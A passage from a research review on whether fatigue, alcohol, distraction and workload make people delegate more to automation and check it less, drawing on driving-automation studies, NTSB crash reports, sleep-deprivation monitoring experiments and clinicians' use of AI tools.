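Some researchers track changes in human reliability, but for systems in which the AI decides which cases to pass to a person. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) criticize most existing methods for treating human experts as "static oracles". In their model, a simulated expert's accuracy can fall as the expert handles more cases, but cases the AI handles are assumed not to tire the expert. That is reasonable when nobody watches the AI's cases, but it would leave out any effect on someone who had to supervise them. Mou and colleagues estimate the expert's current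 reliability from recent answers. Their system receives those answers only for cases it has passed on, so it gets no new information about the expert while it handles cases itself.

Tests with planted errors have limits too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people must tell real warning signs from everything else. Someone who rejects all of an agent's work catches every error, so a test must also count how often people reject sound work. The system's own errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. In the illustrative case with harder evening tasks, the engineer misses 47.5% of the agent's own errors but would miss 35% of errors planted evenly across her delegated work, a ratio of about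 1.36. A test with planted errors would therefore make her checking look better than it is.

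## Do drivers switch on automation when they are tired, drunk or distracted?

An office log shows that someone delegated a task but rarely shows what state they were in. In a car, though, the computer records when a driver turns automation on, and a camera can measure how long the driver's eyes stay closed before and afterwards. Researchers can also put people in a simulator, ask how tired they are and then let them choose whether to turn automation on.

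### A free choice in the simulator

Neubauer and colleagues ran the most direct test. Participants drove for 35 minutes on a monotonous simulated road. One group could choose to use full automation for five minutes at a time, while the other drove manually throughout. Everyone reported their fatigue, stress and workload before and after the drive. In the last five minutes, the automation was unavailable and drivers had to respond to an emergency. *Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention*, a set of slides by Matthews, one of the experimenters, reports a sample of 184 people. Of the 93 who could use the automation, 44 did.

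Drivers who reported fatigue before the drive were more likely to use the automation. The automation can't have caused that fatigue, so the result fits a selection effect. Having the option to automate didn't make the drive any less tiring or stressful. Drivers who used the automation became more distressed than those who didn't, especially if they were prone to fatigue. But these drivers had chosen to use it, and some of them might have become distressed during the half-hour drive anyway.

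The group with the option also began steering later in the emergency. This comparison is fairer because the experimenters decided who got the option. More than half of that group never used the automation, so the delay among those who did may have been longer than the group's average. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to use the automation may also have distracted drivers. The emergency came after the automation had become unavailable, so it tested how people drive after a spell of automation and provides little evidence of how well they catch its errors while it is running.

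Matthews's slides state that drivers' "engagement" before the drive predicted greater use of automation, and they describe low engagement, meaning tiredness, apathy and distractibility, as central to fatigue. Read literally, this means that fresher drivers used the automation more, which contradicts the published paper's main finding. A second set of slides, Matthews's *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, repeats the wording. The slides may have left out the word "low", or the paper may have used a different measure of fatigue. The paper is explicit and deserves more weight than a line on a slide, but the best direct evidence that tired drivers choose automation is a result from 93 people that one of the paper's authors has summarized in two incompatible ways.

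Handing over control was also unusually attractive in the simulator because full automation did all the driving and a mistake could hurt nobody. A Level 2 system gives a tired driver less relief because she must still watch the road, and she knows that a crash could hurt someone. The experiment did not involve alcohol.

### Drowsiness on real roads

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, looked for drowsiness in video of ordinary driving. Their report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by the US motoring association, used two data sets. In one, 120 people each drove a loaned car for four weeks. The other covered 50 privately owned cars for a year. All the cars could control their speed and help with steering, but some of the privately owned ones only nudged the car back when it drifted out of its lane, which falls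 short of Level 2.

The researchers rated a driver as drowsy if her eyes were at least 80% closed for more than 12% of a minute, or about seven seconds. They counted the drowsy periods with the systems on and off.

| Data set | Systems in use | Drowsy periods | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaned cars, no matching | Speed and steering | 17 of 317 | 5.4% |
| Loaned cars, no matching | One of the two | 10 of 265 | 3.8% |
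| Loaned cars, no matching | Neither | 10 of 290 | 3.4% |
| Owners' cars, matched | Speed and steering | 1 of 179 | 0.6% |
| Owners' cars, matched | Neither, though both available | 0 of 174 | 0% |

In the loaned cars, drowsiness was about two percentage points more common with both systems on than with neither, a difference that could easily be chance. If the 872 periods were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.3 to +5.2 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the periods came from at most 120 people and a few sleepy drivers could account for many of the drowsy periods.

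Even a solid difference could reflect selection, an effect of use or dull roads. Matching rules out some of these explanations. Dunn and colleagues looked to match each period when an owner used the systems with one when the same person drove at a similar speed, on the same weekday and at the same time of day, with the systems available but off. Habitually tired drivers who always use automation can't distort that comparison, nor can a general tendency to use it on late drives.

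Matching can't account for one night of poor sleep. Suppose a driver sleeps badly before a Tuesday commute and turns the systems on, then sleeps well before the same commute a week later and leaves them off. The two drives match on everything the researchers recorded, but she was already tired when she turned the systems on. Any remaining difference in drowsiness would still combine the effect of using the systems with drivers' tendency to turn them on when tired.

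Matching on time of day can also hide a tendency for tired people to delegate more. If drivers turn automation on at two in the morning because they are sleepy at that hour, matching removes that selection effect. The matched data are better suited to studying how automation affects drivers than when they choose to use it. With one drowsy period in 353, the data can't settle either question, and they don't rule out a difference as large as the one in the loaned cars.

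In their summary, Dunn and colleagues suggest that the higher rate in the loaned-car figures may come from drivers having too little to do, but in their results section they conclude that there was no substantial underload of this kind. Long trips don't explain much either, because the drowsy periods in the loaned cars came 31 minutes into a trip on average, compared with 27 minutes for the others.

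In the owners' cars, when a Tesla alerted its driver to take over immediately, the driver was drowsy in 6 of 68 cases (8.8%), compared with 0.6% for ordinary driving with both systems on. That is worrying because, if the pattern held up, drivers would be sleepiest when they most needed to take over. But the loaned cars showed less drowsiness around alerts than in ordinary automated driving, so the pattern may not be general.

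### A day each week without automation

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, avoided some of these problems. They lent Level 2 cars to 30 commuters for six to eight weeks and told them to leave the automation off one day a week. Drivers could not save that day for when they felt fresh, so it should have included roughly the usual mix of tired and rested drives.

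The comparison therefore reflects both when drivers choose to use automation and how using it affects them. Drivers would look more tired while using it than on the forbidden days if they saved it for when they were tired, or if it made them sleepy. Cooper and colleagues found no significant rise in fatigue. Unless two opposite effects canceled out, that is evidence against a large effect of either kind on this group's commutes.

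The group was small, though, and its members had little room to be selective. The researchers had encouraged them to use the automation whenever they thought it safe, and on the interstate they used it more than 70% of the time. Even if someone who used it that often always turned it on when she was tired, the share of her automated driving done while tired would be at most about 1.4 times the share for all her driving. Someone who rarely uses automation could favor it much more strongly when tired, and she could be tired on nearly all her automated trips.

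These drivers did choose manual control more often when driving was demanding. In a survey reported in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), the same 30 people said they were less likely to use the automation in riskier road conditions. So overload seems to affect delegation differently in a car than at a desk. An overloaded office worker can hand over one of several tasks, but for a driver in heavy rain or dense traffic, the overload comes from the driving itself, and Level 2 systems handle these conditions worst. Taking back control then is sensible, and it works against the selection effect because the automation is left to handle easier stretches of road.

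Time of day offers another indirect test. If sleepy and drunk drivers relied heavily on automation, its use should rise late at night. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (2024), a Virginia Tech analysis of 47 vehicles, found that people used Level 2 features at about the same times of day as they drove in general. They used the features mostly on motorways, and kept them on for about 32% of the time on trips where they used them.

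That makes it unlikely that drivers use automation mainly as a night-time aid, but a preference for it among the few most impaired drivers could easily go unnoticed in the late-night average. Suppose one late-night driver in twenty is drunk, and drunk drivers use automation for 64% of their driving while everyone else uses it for 32%. The late-night average would rise only to 33.6%. Tired people also drive at all hours, including nurses going home in the morning after a night shift.

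AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan for a larger study of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The study will examine whether drivers turn Level 2 systems on when they are becoming drowsy or are about to do something distracting. As of July 2026 the foundation had published the plan but no results. The most useful data should come from the minutes just before drivers turn the system on. If their eyes are already starting to close, that would suggest that drivers choose automation when they are drowsy, whereas if their eyes start to close only afterwards, that would suggest that using it makes them drowsy.

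### Distraction before and after

Distraction, like drowsiness, could be either a cause or an effect of using automation. A driver may turn on the automation because she wants to answer a message, or she may pick up her phone because the car is steering well and she has little to do.

In Dunn and colleagues' matched data, drivers were more distracted with both systems on. Their odds of doing something else that needed their eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high as when the systems were available but off. While doing so, 7.0% of their glances away from the road lasted more than two seconds, compared with 0.4% when the systems were off. In the loaned cars, however, drivers did such things more often when driving manually.

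Dunn and colleagues attribute the difference to experience. People who had a car for only four weeks were still learning what it could do and may not have trusted it, while owners had time to grow comfortable. Strayer and colleagues' findings only partly fit this explanation. Their drivers did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed, but the increase was similar whether or not the automation was on, so they may just have relaxed as they got used to the car. But when Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed regular users of three Level 2 systems, about 200 for each, the users said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving without it.

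None of these comparisons shows whether the automation or the distraction came first. If drivers turn on the automation in order to text, a stricter alert may stop them from using it, but they will still want to text, and some may then do so while steering the car themselves. If the automation leads them to text, they would have paid more attention without it.

### What Tesla drivers report

Drivers can explain in interviews why they turned a system on, which camera footage can't show. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Level 2 systems in the first half of 2022. Autopilot was designed for motorways, while FSD Beta, which was still unfinished, also worked on city streets.

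Several drivers described using automation when they were less able to supervise it. One used Autopilot when tired, to lean back and take "a mental break for a few minutes". Another liked to have it on when expecting to be distracted by music or a phone call, and said it was also handy after "a few too many drinks". A third, who was afraid of falling asleep for a second or two on night drives, felt much safer with the system as a backup. That driver might be right, if the alternative was to make the same drive without it.

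Other drivers had fallen asleep. One nodded off briefly after 17 or 18 hours of driving, and then decided to remove the weight that made the car register hands on the steering wheel. Another nodded off with both hands on the wheel, so the car did not detect that the driver was asleep.

Nordhoff and colleagues count 22 people who relied on Autopilot too much and 15 who let their minds wander or drove fatigued while using it. The first group also includes people who used it in bad weather or trusted it too far, so the number who turn it on when tired or drunk may be lower than 22 of the 103 participants. It could also be higher, since the interviewers asked about benefits and risks in general and many people would not volunteer that they drive after drinking. The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited in online Tesla communities, 91% of the participants were men, and Tesla had given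 many of them early access to FSD Beta because of their high safety scores.

The same interviews also contain evidence of the opposite. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) reports seven mentions of drivers turning FSD Beta off, or not using it, because they were tired or had been drinking. A computer counted these by searching the transcripts for key words near each other, so the seven mentions may come from fewer than seven people.

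The contrast between the two products makes sense if tired people want to save effort. In the 2023 analysis, 73 people said that Autopilot reduced their workload, while 25 said that FSD Beta increased it. One FSD Beta user had taken over 43 times in an 11-mile round trip. Supervising a system like that is harder than driving, so a tired person has good reason to drive manually. Supervising Autopilot on an empty motorway is easy as long as nothing goes wrong.

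This suggests that tired drivers will use automation more as it improves. Having to correct the system every few hundred yards discourages them from using it and keeps them awake if they do. If it needs a correction only every few thousand miles, they may be tempted to rest, even though the design still depends on them to make that correction. The interviews date from 2022, so they can't show how much this has already happened with later versions of Tesla's software.

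Carmakers can also encourage drivers to switch on automation when they are tired. WIRED reported in 2025 that Tesla's in-car messages suggested Full Self-Driving to drowsy drivers, although Tesla tells drivers in the owner's manual to pay attention while using it. Because the messages target drowsy drivers, if drivers follow them, more of the system's use will come from the people least fit to supervise it. It is not known how many drivers have done so.

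### A drunk driver in Philadelphia and a distracted one in San Antonio

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, was steering the car and holding it at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai without braking, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

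The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) estimates from a hospital blood test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL when she crashed, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though investigators couldn't tell when. The car's camera recorded her gaze as forward for the last five seconds before the crash, and its software rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her.

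The car's data also show that one minute and 53 seconds before the crash, the driver's eyes were off the road at 77 mph while BlueCruise was available but not steering. Ten seconds later the system was on, and 17 seconds after that it was in hands-free mode. It seems to have been running for less than two minutes, which left little time for the driver to get bored. The driver must have drunk the alcohol before the system came on.

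That establishes that she was drunk when she delegated, but not that drinking was the reason. She had joined the interstate only about 3.4 miles before the crash, so she probably turned the system on within a minute or so. She may have done that on every motorway trip, drunk or sober. She may also have known she was unfit to drive and wanted help, or wanted to use her phone. She told state police at the scene that the car was in "auto drive" mode, but the NTSB could not interview her and never learned how familiar she was with BlueCruise.

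Eight days earlier, another Mach-E had hit a stationary Honda on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. BlueCruise was again in hands-free mode, and the car again did not brake. Police found no signs that the Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, was intoxicated. He was following directions to a charging station, and in the last five seconds he looked mostly at the car's central screen. The NTSB puts his total time looking ahead at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. The car had warned him twice in the previous half minute to watch the road, the second time eight seconds before impact. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

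The drunk driver in San Antonio was the man in the stopped Honda. His blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, and his 1999 car had no automation to turn on.

The NTSB concluded that the Ford drivers in both crashes had relied too much on the system. The San Antonio driver was sober and reading a map, while the Philadelphia driver was drunk and had a phone, and both failed to notice a stopped car. The Philadelphia crash therefore doesn't show how much of the driver's failure was due to alcohol, especially since her speed also gave her less time to react. The San Antonio crash doesn't show that distraction led the driver to delegate, because he may have turned BlueCruise on long before he needed directions.

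### Why crashes can't give a rate

Crashes like the one in Philadelphia, and news stories about drivers found asleep in moving cars, show that people sometimes use automation when they are unfit to supervise it, but not whether such people use it more than others do. We would need to know how often drunk or sleepy drivers turn it on when they have the chance, and how often everyone else does, but most of those trips end safely and leave no public record.

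Crash data also overstate the share of automation users who are drunk, because drunk drivers crash more often. In a hypothetical million motorway trips, 1% involve a drunk driver, and drunk and sober drivers both use automation on 30% of their trips, so there is no selection effect. If drunk drivers crash once in 1,000 trips and sober drivers once in 10,000, there will be about 33 crashes with automation on, and three of them, or 9%, will involve a drunk driver. Someone who saw only the crashes might wrongly conclude that drunk drivers are more likely to use automation, because their share of these crashes is nine times their share of trips.

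It would be better to compare these crashes with those of cars not using automation. In the imagined example, drunk drivers account for 9% of those as well, which correctly suggests no preference. According to the NTSB, 30 to 32% of US traffic deaths in recent years involved alcohol-impaired driving. That figure includes deaths in crashes where any driver was drunk, so it would cover both BlueCruise crashes, although only one of the drivers using BlueCruise was drunk. Two crashes are too few for a useful comparison. Even a comparison of many crashes could mislead, because automation may change the crash risk of drunk and sober drivers by different amounts. If it prevented many drunk crashes, drunk drivers could use it heavily and still be rare in the crash records.

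The crash records are incomplete. US carmakers must report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds, but only once they learn of them. Ford reported 35 such crashes between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned of 16 from drivers or their representatives, and of only two from the cars' wireless data. Ford found out about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. A driver who was drunk or asleep has a reason not to tell the manufacturer that the automation was on, so these crashes may be among the most likely to go unreported. But a driver facing charges may be eager to blame the car.

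## Does a strained person check automation less?

Experimenters can test how much people check automation in different states, while crash records can't show how many errors a tired or drunk driver would have caught at her best. In 2011, the Berlin psychologists Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey reported that people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked the automation more than they did during the day.

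### A night at the life-support controls

The 32 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When a part such as a valve broke, an alarm came on and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. For most of each session, an automated aid suggested a diagnosis, and for half of the students it also handled the fault once they confirmed. To check a diagnosis, students clicked on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore count how many of the necessary readings each student opened.

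Each student worked one session between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and another between 4 and 8 a.m., a week apart. Half did the night session first. At night they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and took 22.7 seconds instead of 19.6 before ordering a repair. Slower thinking might explain the extra three seconds, but it wouldn't explain why they opened more readings.

Late in the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who encountered it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who encountered it at night. Among the daytime students, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while those who rejected it had opened all of them. The students who followed it had also been checking less and less as the session went on.

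These results give a catch rate of 56% by day and 94% at night. Suppose the engineer with the billing program had those rates and, as before, delegated 20% of her tasks when alert and 80% when strained. Her catch rate would be 75% on delegated tasks and 64% over all her tasks, so the selection effect would improve oversight of her delegated work.

That calculation depends heavily on eight people's mistakes. If the time of day made no difference, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 4% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, the figure would have been about 11%. Each student could meet a first failure only once, so this part of the experiment also compares different people, who had done their day and night sessions in opposite orders.

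### Trying harder, and what it costs

The researchers explain their result with the compensatory control model, which the psychologist G. R. J. Hockey set out in 1997. In this model, a person whose fatigue is likely to hurt her performance can put in more effort to protect the goal she cares about most, letting less important ones slip. Or she can lower her standards and spare herself the effort. Hockey calls this second response disengagement.

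The students mostly did the first. With the aid, they diagnosed more than 98% of faults correctly both by day and at night, but they rated the night session as more effortful. They also had to confirm a radio link by clicking on an icon whenever it appeared. By day they did this faster with the aid, but at night their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid.

Another drawback appeared in the last 40 minutes, when the researchers took the aid away. Students who had used the more automated version were much slower to identify faults at night than by day, while those who had used the diagnosis-only version showed no such gap. The more automated aid had been better at keeping tired students' performance up while it worked, but it left them less ready to manage without it. A person backing up automation has to catch its errors and then do the job, and here sleep loss helped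 with catching errors but hurt doing the job afterwards.

In earlier experiments by Hockey and others, sleep-deprived operators had looked at less information, and Reichenbach and her colleagues thought their students might do the same. To explain why the students checked more instead, they suggest that tired people may be more afraid of making mistakes, or may keep clicking to stay awake. The second explanation would apply only when people have time to spare, as these students did.

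The experiment also made checking easy. The researchers had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it before each repair. The alarm signaled when to check, and a check took only a few clicks. The engineer reading four hundred changed lines at ten at night has no alarm to show her which line to examine. The students also had to use the aid, whereas people who choose to hand over work because they are tired may be the least inclined to check it.

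### Later tests

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same simulator to study how the time of day affects performance, without keeping participants awake all night. NASA funded the work because astronauts on long missions may have to deal with failing automation when they are tired. The researchers tested 49 people, some at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m.

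The early group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen readings more often. When the aid first gave wrong advice, they also took more steps to check it than they had with correct advice, while the afternoon group checked no more than usual. The extra checking replicated, but its benefit did not, as time of day made no measurable difference to accuracy. Only 17% of repairs were correct when the aid was wrong, compared with 89% when it was right. Training may explain why the benefit didn't replicate, since people can look at every reading and still miss the error if they don't know what the readings mean. The Berlin students had four hours of practice and then had to pass a test, whereas Clegg and colleagues' participants had about an hour of training on the simulator.

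Clegg and colleagues also had people do four tasks at once, including noticing changes in lights and gauges. With the hardest of the other tasks at its most difficult, people noticed 85% of the time in the afternoon when a red light came on, and 64% of the time at 5 a.m. They considered the lights their least important task, so the drop is what Hockey's model predicts. It is a problem for any design in which people consider watching the automation their least important task.

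Smith and colleagues' sonar study is the closest recent test on people who do the work professionally. The service members accepted 26.8% of the aid's false cues when they were alert, 21.2% after midnight and 23.1% the next morning, when they rated their sleepiness at 8 on a nine-point scale. The data were too weak to establish whether the rate changed, but they show no sign of a large rise. With the aid, the participants also finished faster as the night went on, taking 103 minutes when alert and 73 in the last session. Practice may have improved their performance and hidden some harm from tiredness, because the most tired session always came last.

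In a simulation of air traffic control, people caught fewer errors when they were tired. For *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students watch for aircraft that would pass too close to each other. Automation dealt correctly with 24 of these conflicts and missed six, which the students had to notice and resolve themselves. Every three minutes they rated their fatigue and workload from 1 to 10.

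When a student's fatigue was one point above her own average, her odds of resolving a conflict that the automation had missed were lower by a factor of 1.4. When her workload was one point higher, they were lower by a factor of 1.75. A student who would otherwise have resolved 60% of these conflicts would resolve about 52% with the added fatigue, or 46% with the added workload.

Comparing each student with herself rules out lasting differences between students as an explanation, but Griffiths and colleagues didn't control how tired anyone was. A busy stretch of traffic could have both raised a student's workload rating and made the missed conflict harder to see. The findings have also been inconsistent. In the same team's earlier experiment, with 102 students, workload made no difference and rising fatigue made some people respond faster. Neither result recurred in 2025. When the researchers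 analyzed the two versions of their automation separately, the link with fatigue appeared only in the less automated one, though a direct comparison gave no good evidence that the versions differed.

One difference between the tasks may explain why tired people did well in Berlin and badly in the air traffic study. In the life-support simulator, an alarm sounded for every fault, and the student only had to decide whether to believe the diagnosis. When the air traffic automation missed a conflict, nothing alerted the student. The review *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000) reports a similar divide in work without automation. After a short period of sleep loss, people still do well on complex tasks that follow rules, apparently because they find them interesting and try harder. But they get worse at dealing with the unexpected, revising plans and ignoring distractions.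 Checking a flagged diagnosis against known readings follows rules in a way that noticing a missed conflict does not. An experiment that kept people awake and varied whether an alarm sounded would test this explanation.

The sleep loss in these studies was also unlike most people's. Few employees work after 20 hours awake, but many lose an hour or two of sleep night after night. *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss* (2024) concludes that people who regularly sleep too little may recognize errors less well. The study did not involve automation, so it is only indirect evidence of how such people would oversee a machine.

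### Tired from doing too little

Watching a machine can tire people even if they slept well. The book chapter *Active and passive fatigue states* distinguishes active fatigue, which comes from making constant adjustments, from passive fatigue, which comes from monitoring a system that needs few or no responses.

Saxby, Matthews and colleagues compared the two kinds of fatigue in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013). In their second experiment, 168 students drove a simulated car for 10 or 30 minutes. One group had to steer against frequent gusts of wind, a second drove normally, and a third watched a self-driving car for a failure signal that never came. Then the wind and the automation stopped, and everyone drove the same straight road by hand. About two and a half minutes later, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

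Drivers from the automated car took 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.22 for those who had driven normally and 1.16 for those who had steered against the wind. At 60 mph, a car travels about 14 feet in the 0.16 seconds separating the first two groups. Most drivers in the experiment hit the van, including all 28 who had spent half an hour in the automated car. Some drivers in every other group avoided it.

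The drivers from the automated car also felt less engaged, but they don't seem to have stopped trying. They reported concentrating about as much as those who had driven normally, unlike the people in Hockey's model who give up effort to spare themselves. They braked later than the drivers who had steered against the wind, even though they held their lane more steadily, so lane-keeping would have been a misleading measure of alertness.

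It is less clear that fatigue caused the slow braking. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) describes a follow-up with 180 students in which automation again slowed emergency braking, but people did not report more fatigue than they did with manual driving. Drivers who have not touched the wheel for a while may need a few minutes to get back the feel of driving, even if they aren't tired. That could also help explain the late steering in Neubauer and colleagues' experiment. Either way, the delay comes from using automation, but if drivers are slow because they are out of practice, more rest would do little to help.

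The drivers with active fatigue, who had steered against gusts of wind, reacted as fast as any other group. This suggests that hard work doesn't slow people's reactions afterward, but the gusts had stopped by the time the van appeared, so the experiment doesn't show how well people respond while still overloaded.

### Taking over after a short night

In Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues' *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, 60 people drove a simulator. Half had slept less than five hours on average and drove late in the evening. The other half had slept normally and drove by day. In each half, 15 people drove by hand and 15 used a Level 3 system, which didn't require them to watch the road.

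Trained observers rated everyone's tiredness from signs such as drooping eyelids and yawning. Half of the short sleepers using automation were moderately tired within 25 minutes, while those driving by hand took about 40 minutes to reach that point. Some people in the automated cars fell asleep, and even some who had slept well showed signs of strong tiredness.

When heavy rain began, the automated cars signaled their drivers to take over. Short sleepers took 3.2 seconds on average to switch the system off, and the others took 2.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sleep loss. The researchers triggered the request for short sleepers once they became moderately tired, but let the others ride for about an hour first, and by then observers rated the well-slept drivers as moderately tired too. The experiment therefore compared people tired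 from a short night with people tired from the ride, and it had no alert drivers using automation.

*Tiredness and level 3*, a fuller report on the same experiment by UDV, the German insurers' accident research group, times each step of the takeover. Nine in ten drivers using automation looked at the road within a second, had their hands and feet on the controls within three or four, and had switched the system off within six or seven. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for nine in ten to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, up to six seconds longer than for people who had been driving all along. At the simulator's 120 km/h, a car travels 400 to 500 meters in 12 to 15 seconds. The car in front braked hard after five seconds, so many drivers had to respond before they had taken in the traffic around them.

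UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* concludes that most tired drivers can manage about as well as manual drivers if the car warns them 12 to 15 seconds ahead. That is encouraging for Level 3, provided the car can detect that early that it is approaching its limits. It doesn't help when a Level 2 system fails to detect a stopped car, as in San Antonio and Philadelphia, because the driver then has to catch the error without a request to take over.

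Researchers have good reason to keep tired people off real roads, but this limits what road tests can show. According to CleanTechnica's *NASA Finds What I Did*, a University of Utah review board halted a 2018 study of driver assistance because participants kept falling asleep, often without realizing it. The study resumed with stricter screening to exclude sleepy and intoxicated people, so its results describe the drivers most fit to supervise the automation.

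### Too many jobs at once

The best evidence that strain weakens checking comes from people with too much to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were catching far fewer of its failures than those with the variable one. When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught the routine's failures very efficiently whether its reliability was constant or variable.

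Someone with three tasks has less time for each, so some drop in checking is unavoidable and may even be sensible. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because both groups had the same three tasks, and only the people whose automation kept changing found time to watch it. Busy people seem to check automation less when it performs consistently, even if it performs poorly.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts become complacent too, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either, according to the paper. The Berlin experiment partly supports this. Seven of the 16 students who saw the wrong diagnosis during the day accepted it, even though the researchers had warned all of them to check.

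### What differs between kinds of strain

The evidence doesn't support one answer for every kind of strain. Strain can also affect how well people catch an error differently from how well they do the job afterwards, so the table reports the two separately where the experiments allow it.

| Strain | Checking the system | Taking over from it |
|---|---|---|
| A night without sleep | People checked flagged diagnoses more (Reichenbach and colleagues). They accepted false sonar cues about as often (Smith and colleagues). | Manual work suffered after people lost the more automated aid (Reichenbach and colleagues). |
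| One short night | No direct test of the catch rate. | Possibly slower, but the comparison group was tired too (Vogelpohl and colleagues). |
| Passive fatigue | No direct test of the catch rate. | Drivers braked later in an emergency (Saxby and colleagues), though fatigue may not be the cause. |
| Multitasking or high workload | People caught fewer failures of steady automation (Parasuraman and colleagues). | People resolved fewer missed conflicts when they felt more loaded (Griffiths and colleagues), which combines noticing with acting. |
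| Time pressure | People followed wrong chatbot answers about as often with a time limit as without (Shaw and Nave). | Little direct evidence. |
| Alcohol | No direct test. | No direct test. |

Shaw and Nave's short puzzles are weak evidence of how time pressure affects people at work, partly because so many participants followed the chatbot's mistakes even without a time limit that hurrying had less room to make things worse. Pathologists reading slides under time pressure, with an AI's estimate in front of them, are a better test.

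The largest gap in the evidence is alcohol, which comes up often in worries about strained drivers. Experimenters could test its effect directly in a simulator by giving volunteers a measured dose, letting the automation fail and counting who noticed. The results for sleep loss are a poor substitute. The Berlin students could compensate because they knew they were tired and cared about avoiding mistakes, and some studies have found that sleep deprivation makes people less willing to take risks. Alcohol may well have the opposite effect. A driver who feels fine after four glasses of wine sees no reason to check the car more carefully, and she may not be able to even if she tries.

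## Do clinicians lean on AI more when they are short of time or sleep?

Hospitals should be a good place to study this, because doctors work nights and long shifts, and hospital software records much of what they do. But studies of how much clinicians rely on AI may measure how often they open a tool, how often they accept its output or how often they miss its errors. Strain could raise some of these and lower others. A rushed doctor might open a tool less often because typing a question takes time, yet read the answer less carefully when she does use it.

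Measures of reliance can differ widely even when clinicians are under no special strain. For 16 weeks, 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital could answer patients' messages by starting from an AI draft or a blank reply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that they started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages (58%), but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227 (25%). Neither figure shows whether they caught the drafts' mistakes. One draft advised a patient with norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample, and the clinician rewrote the reply to say four. That may have been a correction or just extra caution, and a count of changed words doesn't show which.

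### Who opens the tool, and when

The most direct comparison of shifts is a small survey of hospitalists, who look after patients on the wards. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, 32 of 48 day-shift staff and 4 of 6 night-shift staff said they used AI in their clinical work, two-thirds of each group. With only six people on nights, the true share for night staff could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The figures also count anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't show whether night staff use it more often.

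Usage logs could provide better evidence. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analyzed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 staff at Duke gave to Scout, a tool that searches and summarizes a patient's record. Every task had a timestamp, so Duke could match the tasks to shifts, but the paper's main findings concern adoption, roles and cost. The fifth of staff who used Scout most accounted for 59% of the tasks, so comparing each person's use on night and day shifts would keep a few heavy users who happen to work nights from distorting the result.

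Scout's speed also affects whether a rushed doctor would use it. Half of its answers took more than 40 seconds, and one in ten took more than two and a half minutes. A doctor who wants a single lab result may be able to look it up faster herself. But in an earlier randomized trial, Scout cut the time people spent on tasks by 37.6%, so a doctor facing a long record has good reason to use it when she is short of time.

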